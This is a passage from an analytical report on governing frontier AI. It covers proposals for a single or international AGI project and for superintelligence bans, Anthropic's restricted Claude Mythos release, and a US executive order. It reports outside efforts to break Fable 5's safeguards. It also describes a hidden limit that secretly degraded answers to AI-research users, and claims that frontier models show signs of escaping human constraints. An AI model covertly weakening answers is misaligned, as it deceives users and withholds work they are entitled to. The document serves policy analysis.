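The last design is meant to keep the safety benefits of a single project without giving it control over how everyone uses AI. One body would do all the pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data. It would test the resulting base models for catastrophic risks and then share them with private companies, which would adapt them, build products and compete for customers. Forethought mentions this as a way to limit a centralised project's power. A fuller version posted on a discussion forum would include more than five such companies and bar the central body from everything except pre-training, safety work and closely related research.

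The arrangement would end the Western race to train ever larger models, while competition would keep prices down and give the public access. The central body could not charge monopoly prices for finished products or spend the profits on political lobbying. This would partly resemble American nuclear power after 1954, when private companies could run reactors on government-owned fuel.

Companies that now build on other developers' models would probably gain most, because they would get a base model as good as anyone else's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose their main advantage, so they would have good reason to oppose the plan or to insist on running the central body themselves.

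Sharing the models could also undo some of the safety benefits. If each company received a copy of the weights, a thief would again have several targets, and the companies might race to remove safeguards that annoyed their customers. The central body could keep the weights on its own computers and let companies adapt the models there, but it could then cut off any company it disliked.

The central body would also have each new model before anyone else. Under the fuller version, it could train AI agents to help with its own research, so it would have some of the most powerful uses of AI in-house. Forethought's proposal would require it to share models close to its best, but not necessarily the best one. The power of the companies and the public would depend on the size of the gap between the shared models and the best one, and the central body would know more about that gap than any outsider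 trying to enforce the rule.

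## Proposals for one international project or a ban on all others

A national body that trained every American frontier model would answer, at best, to American voters. Other countries would have no say in what it built, and China would have reason to fear it. Some safety advocates therefore accept the case for a single developer but want several governments to own it. Others want to ban superintelligence because they think nobody knows how to build it safely, and that a committee of governments would know no better than a company.

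### Who would own the project and who would vote

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the plan closest to a world monopoly, in which the consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations outside the consortium, make cloud companies enforce the limit and refuse to export AI chips to countries that did not join. Researchers would work at an isolated site, perhaps in Singapore, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. They would have to make models at existing levels of ability provably safe before building stronger ones. Members would share the results, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines.

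Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this, and they propose no voting rule. They expect inclusion to conflict with security, and would handle this by having many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would therefore give up their own right to build advanced AI and trust a laboratory that their scientists might never enter. *Taking control* (2023) also proposes that MAGIC prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally, which means the monopolist would police its own competitors.

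Forethought, whose researchers had leaned against a single Western project in 2024, published a more detailed and more US-led plan in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Its core idea is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States make the rest. Forethought describes the work as unfinished and does not plan to pursue it further.

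Under Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could make ordinary decisions alone. Eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualify because they already exchange intelligence with the United States, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because the chip industry depends on them. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

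With nine founders, six would have to agree to a release, so any four of America's partners could block it. The United States could meet the separate requirement for two-thirds of the votes alone, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent set aside for later investors, and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and only the rule about founders would restrain it.

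Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least six would have to act together to unlock them. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Everyone else would need permission to train a model using more than 10^27 operations. This limit is 1,000 times higher than MAGIC's, so it would affect far fewer developers.

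Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The allies would probably have no formal vote, and the American government would consult them and then decide. Their influence would come from their ability to withdraw money, engineers and chip-making equipment. Belfield compared this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranked it best on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. He thinks involving allies would make it harder, for example, for a president to plan a surprise attack with AI, because several governments would have to know about it.

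Companies would keep a share of the profits, partly because Belfield thinks buying them out would cost trillions of dollars. The projects they still ran separately would eventually join the partnership. Under a companion agreement, countries without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) instead suggests leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The host government could still ban unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks long-established property rights may survive the arrival of AGI better than a new institution would. Chinese or Saudi shareholders would also have a reason to want the company to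 succeed.

Bostrom supports the claim of fairness with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans owned a project equally and no one else had a share, 95.8 per cent of humanity would own nothing and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal, but slightly less so than the American project.

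This comparison works better for profits than for control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If founders held 1 per cent of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. He says that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too, but nothing in the model guarantees it. In the version with only one company, governments might also subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. Its shareholders would then collect the profits from a monopoly that governments had created.

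| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Member states | Countries and companies, with 52% for the US | The US, its allies and companies | Shareholders worldwide |
| Who decides | Member states, with no voting rule yet | The US on ordinary matters; six of nine founders must also back major ones | The US, after consulting its partners | Shareholders and the board, within the host country's laws |
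| Who gets the benefits | Member countries | Members, plus other countries that accept the training limit | Partners, on terms they negotiate | Shareholders and paying customers |
| Outside developers | May not train above 10^24 operations | Need permission above 10^27 | Join the partnership or lose access to chips | Compete freely, or face restrictions and takeover if there is one chosen company |

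### The case for having no project at all

A monopoly makes AI safer only if the monopolist knows how to control what it builds. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal in 2023 and now runs the campaign group ControlAI, no longer seems to expect a monopolist to know how. In June 2026 he argued in the online magazine Persuasion that an international ban on superintelligence was the only solution, because researchers had no prospect of a technical way to keep it under control.

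The best-known demand for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. It called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It did not explain how to enforce the ban.

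Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which they could later open to other countries. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Members would impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence, and might go further to disrupt its work.

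The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. Eventually a home computer might be enough. Inspectors would rely on whistleblowers and interview researchers in the field, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

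A ban of this kind would benefit some companies commercially. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a replacement for the strongest models. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, was already over the limit. If a company had a powerful closed model when the treaty took effect, no competitor could lawfully reproduce it. The company might still oppose the treaty, because it would lose the growth its investors had paid for. Once bound by the treaty, though, it would have little reason to welcome a relaxation that let in new rivals. The draft treaty has no rule on what such a company may charge.

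Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that, without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks a few people could control it, but anyone who doubts either point will see the surveillance as the more immediate danger.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that inspired much of the treaty campaign, devotes most of its argument to why superintelligence would be fatal and much less to why a treaty is the best response or why governments need one now.

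In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, recommended slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In its scenario, *Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others were doing. To make the deal hard to break, each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the two would build them where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the examples of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

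A country would gain more by cheating under a complete ban than under *Plan A*. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. A secret project using the other 1 per cent would fall behind the open projects under *Plan A*, but a ban would stop those projects. If a dangerous training run needed a tenth of the world's AI compute for three months, a cheat with 1 per cent could finish it in 30 months and would have no competitor. A ban therefore needs better inspectors than a slowdown does.

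### How a ban might end

Most people who want a ban expect it to end, and countries will want to know how before they sign. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents for such an ending in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties named a condition that would show its work was complete and bring the whole treaty to an end. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early, as the United States did in 2002 when it withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences.

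Finke compared several ways to decide when to raise a limit on training. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but AI might not be safe by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge progress in safety research more accurately, but governments might refuse to let outsiders decide. Waiting for a long period without AI accidents is risky because weak models could behave well for years and stronger ones might still not.

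Scher and colleagues also list a joint global project among the conditions that might justify lifting their proposed ban. A single project would remove the pressure to race, as long as everyone else stayed under the limit, and it would be easy to tell whether it existed. But its existence would not show that anyone had solved the safety problem, and Finke points out that the project could become more powerful than any member state. A country whose participation the treaty required could also keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

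Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started building.

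The proposal is weak if talks fail. A country that thought it could win a race would only need to reject every proposed condition and extension, and after five years it would be free to race. Scher and colleagues avoid this by tying the end of their ban to evidence of safety, but their treaty might last for decades, and fewer governments would sign it.

### Who would join, cheat or stay out

The United States has the most to lose from a ban because it is ahead. Finke puts its lead over China at about seven months. It would lose much less under Forethought's plan, since it could keep most of the control while other countries helped to pay, supplied engineers and gave it priority for chips. But an American government that expects to win alone has little reason to accept even a veto by four allies. In November 2026 President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any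 form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Four in five American voters want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats won large majorities in the November elections, but Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks tighter controls on chip exports could pass and would give America more leverage in any treaty negotiations with China.

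A freeze would benefit China at the expense of the United States because China would stop falling behind. Under the Scher draft, China would also sit on the Executive Council as an equal. It would gain far less from the plans led by Washington. Forethought invites China to buy shares but not to be a founder, and it leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make it easier for China to join.

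Chinese officials increasingly describe the danger in terms familiar to Western safety advocates. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for AI to be secure and controllable, according to ECNS's *China hailed for boosting global AI push* (2026), and announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. In November 青原 wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay for the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warned that AI might develop goals of its own during an intelligence explosion (a burst of very rapid improvement) and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests the wording was deliberate.

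The same essay accuses certain unnamed countries of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. An American-led project with eight chosen partners would closely fit that description. 青原 asks for a flexible and inclusive system of cooperation, which is much looser than a ban. China's warnings therefore suit its interests, since it is short of advanced chips, but they may also be sincere. An offer to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be better evidence of sincerity than any essay. Western warnings attract similar suspicion. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urges governments to take Anthropic's alarm seriously without using it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories.

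When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the American side announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said its aims included sharing good practice in testing models and warning each other of serious incidents. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced this on television, but no written statement from the talks included it. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

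None of these agreements limits what either country may train. They resemble the first stage of the Scher plan, which starts by building confidence and adds prohibitions later. Hotlines are also useful to countries that intend to keep racing, so the talks are weak evidence that a ban is coming.

Middle powers have less to give up, since few of them could build a frontier model alone. Those that hold essential parts of the chip supply chain could bargain hard. Belfield imagines them threatening to start their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers and cheap Scandinavian electricity. He doubts the threat would be fully credible, because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection. Britain's exclusion from atomic work after 1946 is a reason for allies to get their rights in writing before they hand over anything valuable.

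Countries with nothing to bargain with could accept the training limit in return for a share of the project. Forethought would reserve 10 per cent of the shares for all countries that accepted it, half divided equally and half by population. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, a country of 50 million people would receive about $576 million, or less than $12 a person. The United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 a person, though Americans would have paid for their share. The smaller country would still do better than under a purely American project that shared nothing, and refusing the limit would cut it out of trade in AI.

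### Could the project become a world government?

The most serious objection to an international project is that, if it built AGI first, it could end up ruling everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI followed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm every army and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

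Forethought reasons that a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A consortium would be harder to restrain, since it would have more of the world's military strength and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Adding countries to a project therefore weakens outside checks on it, leaving everyone dependent on its internal checks.

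Forethought's main reply is that several governments would watch one another and could oppose any partner that became authoritarian. This is an advantage over a national project if the partners could act in time. Under the Intelsat plan, the United States would manage daily affairs and might learn of a breakthrough first. The other partners would then depend more on the kill switches than on their votes, and the switches would have to work even though the United States would be best placed to disable them.

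Forethought also wants a permanent arrangement to replace this one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated their first agreement, but a satellite network gave no member the power to refuse a new one. Fixed voting shares would prevent a country from gaining power by creating millions of digital citizens, but they would also preserve today's balance of power long after the reasons for it had gone. Countries outside the project would get money and a promise that it would respect their sovereignty, but they would have no way to enforce that promise.

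Critics may ask why only democracies should govern something that could rule the world. Forethought answers that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people adds far more diversity of moral views than expanding the coalition to all eight billion. It also thinks the United States would never accept a global vote. The first argument is about how good the coalition's decisions would be, and does little to justify excluding the billions of people who would have to live with them.

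Bostrom's model avoids creating a new political body, but its protection depends on the host government keeping its promise not to seize the company, even when seizing it would be most valuable. Forethought expects a government to intervene. A ban avoids the problem while it lasts, but the problem returns if the ban ends in a single global project.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI would improve once it could do its own research. Gradual progress would give rivals time to respond, as Katzke and Futerman noted of national projects, and the consortium would probably remain one powerful institution among several. But Forethought wants a monopoly largely so that the consortium's managers can pause development during a sudden leap in AI ability. Anyone who dismisses the fear of world government because they expect no such leap therefore also gives up one of the best reasons for the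 monopoly.

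## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026

A company can restrict its own model without anyone's agreement, whereas international consortia and bans on superintelligence have only been proposed. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and let only chosen organisations use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic set a price for the model that same day, which OpenAI had not done when it held back GPT-2 in 2019.

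### Why defenders went first

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years. Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any company that trains a model with enough of that skill will probably produce one that can find and exploit software flaws as well.

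Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, but defenders have more to do once they find a flaw. They have to confirm it, write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to fully patch a flaw at 43 days, up from 32, according to the security company Eclypsium. An attacker who got Mythos on the same day as everyone else could therefore have had weeks to exploit the flaws it found. In a joint report, three security organisations forecast that attackers with AI were "likely to" overwhelm organisations in the near term, according to CyberScoop.

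Anthropic also believed the head start would be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

### Project Glasswing and its successors

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

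Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million each. After using the credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

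| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with most hacking and biology requests diverted to a weaker model |
| 9 June | Glasswing members | Mythos 5, with the limits on hacking lifted |
| 21 August | Customers with business subscriptions | Mythos 5 scans of their own code, without direct access to the model |
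| 6 October | Applicants who passed vetting | Mythos 5.1 and other models, in three tiers |

Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) also reported the June expansion, which brought in power, water, healthcare and communications organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect over 100 million people.

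A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same trained model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect risky requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outsiders paid to break the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40 per cent of the price of Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how Anthropic suspended both models days after their release because of a US government order. Anthropic later restored them.

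In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the merged programme's three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. Red Team Access, for organisations only, adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. Existing Glasswing members moved into this top tier without a new review for the models they already used.

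The access tier greatly affects what a customer gets from the same model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed four attempts with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI responded to Glasswing within a week, and on 14 April announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its wider security programme by verifying their identity and applying objective criteria. Willison (2026), a programmer, noted that people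 could qualify for looser limits by submitting a photo of a government ID.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. At the end of April, shortly after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos, Altman said the model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go first to "critical cyber defenders" (*After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*). The rollout began on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

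OpenAI applied the same approach to biology. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for drug discovery on 16 April and offered it only to qualified business customers in the United States. Customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have controls against misuse. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and three large consulting firms were available to help organisations find valuable uses for the model. Eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait until September. The misuse controls fit a safety motive, while the involvement of consultants suggests that OpenAI also saw vetted access as a way to sell to large companies.

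### Safety and the commercial explanations

The best-supported commercial explanation for the restricted release is a shortage of compute. Stratechery pointed out in April that Anthropic was already short of chips for its existing models. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so opening Mythos to them would have used chips that could serve customers who pay per token. The shortage was also evident in June, when Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity.

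A shortage of computing capacity doesn't explain why Anthropic vetted its customers. The company could have sold Mythos at $125 per million output tokens to anyone willing to pay, and raised the price if demand exceeded capacity. OpenAI also restricted its most permissive security models while telling investors that it was adding computing capacity faster than Anthropic.

OpenAI sold its general model, GPT-5.5, and restricted only the version with fewer refusals, whereas Anthropic initially withheld all of Mythos, including abilities unrelated to hacking. OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough for a broad release, but Anthropic wrote in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. This disagreement could explain why the companies acted differently, and so could Anthropic's shortage of chips. The timing of Fable 5 does not show which explanation is right,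 because by June Anthropic had both better safeguards and a model it could sell for less than half the price. Anthropic's internal estimates of how many customers it could have served in April would help, as the founders' emails did in OpenAI's case.

Protection against distillation explains less of the decision to restrict the model. Limiting access to a short list of known companies keeps out the kind of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says Chinese laboratories used. But in June Anthropic sold the model's general abilities to the public, relying on a classifier to catch copying, and kept the hacking abilities restricted. A company worried mainly about imitators would have tried harder to protect the coding and reasoning abilities that rivals most wanted to copy. This is the best evidence that fear of misuse was a real motive, at least by June.

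Some critics thought that claims about the model's danger were good advertising for Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Stratechery compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but added that the wolf eventually came in the story. It supported using Mythos to fix software before attackers had anything similar.

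A true warning attracts as much publicity as a false one, so the publicity alone is weak evidence of motive. Evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated would be stronger, but the outside tests that Anthropic cites mostly suggest that it didn't. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison involves two Anthropic models and two versions of Firefox, so it doesn't answer Schneier. Mythos ranked first on two academic benchmarks, but they measure how well a model exploits flaws rather than how well it finds them, and Anthropic supported their development. A better test would give several companies' models the same code and budget.

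The remaining explanation is that Glasswing helped Anthropic win large customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and both, like Microsoft, sell access to its models through their cloud services. All three also maintain software that billions of people use, so Anthropic would have invited them even if security had been its only concern. A list of the organisations that Anthropic turned down, with its reasons, would be more informative than the list of partners. Axios concluded that selective access let both AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals.

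Anthropic has since used the restriction to develop its security business. In August it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It argued that customers who receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches cannot easily use the model for attacks. This precaution is sensible, and it also gave customers a reason to buy Anthropic's product instead of a competitor's.

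### The hidden limit on AI research

Another of Fable 5's restrictions protected Anthropic from competitors more directly. When a user asked for help developing frontier language models, the system could secretly make its answers less useful. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes the original description, which said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic handled suspected distillation separately, and said from the start that it would tell users when it diverted such a request.

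Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to notes on the original text by jc-aiwiki. An AI researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 had failed or Anthropic had limited it. Anthropic stopped hiding the limit after researchers protested, and now openly diverts such requests to Opus 4.8.

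Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety document for the two models, says the company set the limit because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that the terms of service also forbid using the model to build competing ones, and that the company did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up in AI chips and software.

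Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group Fast.ai, wrote that a company that wants to slow the race should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic's staff continued to use Mythos 5 in their own research, according to the system card. Anthropic might say that the limit was aimed at careless developers and that it is not one of them, but any developer could make that claim, and the limit slowed only Anthropic's competitors. If the limit were mainly about safety, Anthropic would probably exempt rivals that could show an independent auditor they had strong safeguards.

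### Who could defend themselves first

Critics who accept that the danger was real can still object that a private company decided who got protection first. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. All the partners named at launch were American. A hospital or foreign bank that Anthropic did not choose had to wait, though it might have faced the same attackers.

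The October programme has clearer rules, but Anthropic keeps a good deal of discretion. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets the company refuse an applicant because of the legal environment where the applicant operates, or because the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access later. Approved organisations may use the models on their own systems but need separate permission to do security work for clients. When the rules appeared, companies that wanted to build Mythos into products for their customers could not yet apply, although Anthropic had been helping existing partners do this since August. Its choices therefore also affected who could compete in the security business.

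Some organisations had to get access first, and it was reasonable to start with those whose software many others depend on. When Apple or the Linux developers fix a flaw, people who have never heard of Glasswing become safer once they install the update. Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have been fairer to a hospital excluded from the programme, but it would also have given the model to the hospital's attackers.

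This argument supports a delay better than it supports letting Anthropic choose who gets access. The company suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from government and business, might eventually be better placed to do such work. The US government has become involved in choosing the members of the top tier, which gives the choice some public oversight but does little to help applicants in other countries.

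### Did the delay help?

Glasswing uncovered flaws much faster than people fixed them. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14 per cent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and complained that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic had already said in its May report that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws and that publishing details of unpatched ones would help attackers.

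The October figures are larger but show a similar gap between flaws found and flaws fixed. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source code by October. Testers rated more than 33,000 of the total as serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released just over 9,300 patches, about 7 per cent of the total, and that only 33 organisations had supplied data. If each patch fixed one serious flaw, more than 23,000 serious flaws would still have been open. The share of flaws fixed could be higher than 7 per cent, because one patch can fix several flaws and a company can repair its internal systems without releasing a patch. Anthropic thinks the real number of flaws found is at least five times as high, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most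 powerful AI models to more security teams*.

Lack of access to the strongest model may not have been the main obstacle to fixing flaws. Businesses used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than the open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source projects rely on volunteers. Organisations outside Glasswing may therefore have lost less than the critics feared. In August, Anthropic offered open-source projects $35 million in credits for its own models. Projects can use these credits to help write patches, but cannot use them to pay volunteers for reviews.

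In *Mythos one month later*, the security consultant Bruggeman (2026) says the early access gave defenders time to assess the risks. Anthropic (2026) was more cautious, acknowledging in October that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" when it announced further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects.

Counts of flaws and patches do not measure how many attacks the delay prevented. To estimate that, researchers could compare software that Glasswing members scanned with similar software that nobody scanned, and count successful attacks on each after comparable models become widely available. Comparable open-weight models usually follow within six to nine months, so this might soon be possible. Researchers would need to account for differences in security teams, which were probably already better at large companies like those Anthropic chose.

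## The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later his administration used a different law to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, Anthropic had mostly decided for itself who could use its strongest models, through Project Glasswing.

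### A voluntary review

The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on whether their hacking ability meets a classified threshold. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days. Developers can decline to do both, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment.

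Nothing in that section of the order authorises a compulsory licence to develop or release a model. According to Axios' *Scoop*, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, secured this wording because he thought licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture the regulator. The wording protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section and leaves them any powers they had under other laws. Another clause denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

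An earlier draft, which Trump had been due to sign on 21 May, allowed the government up to 90 days. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the draft. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump against it, and he called off the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks feared that voluntary review would work like licensing and that a later president could make it compulsory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had written to the president that week asking for government approval of powerful models before release.

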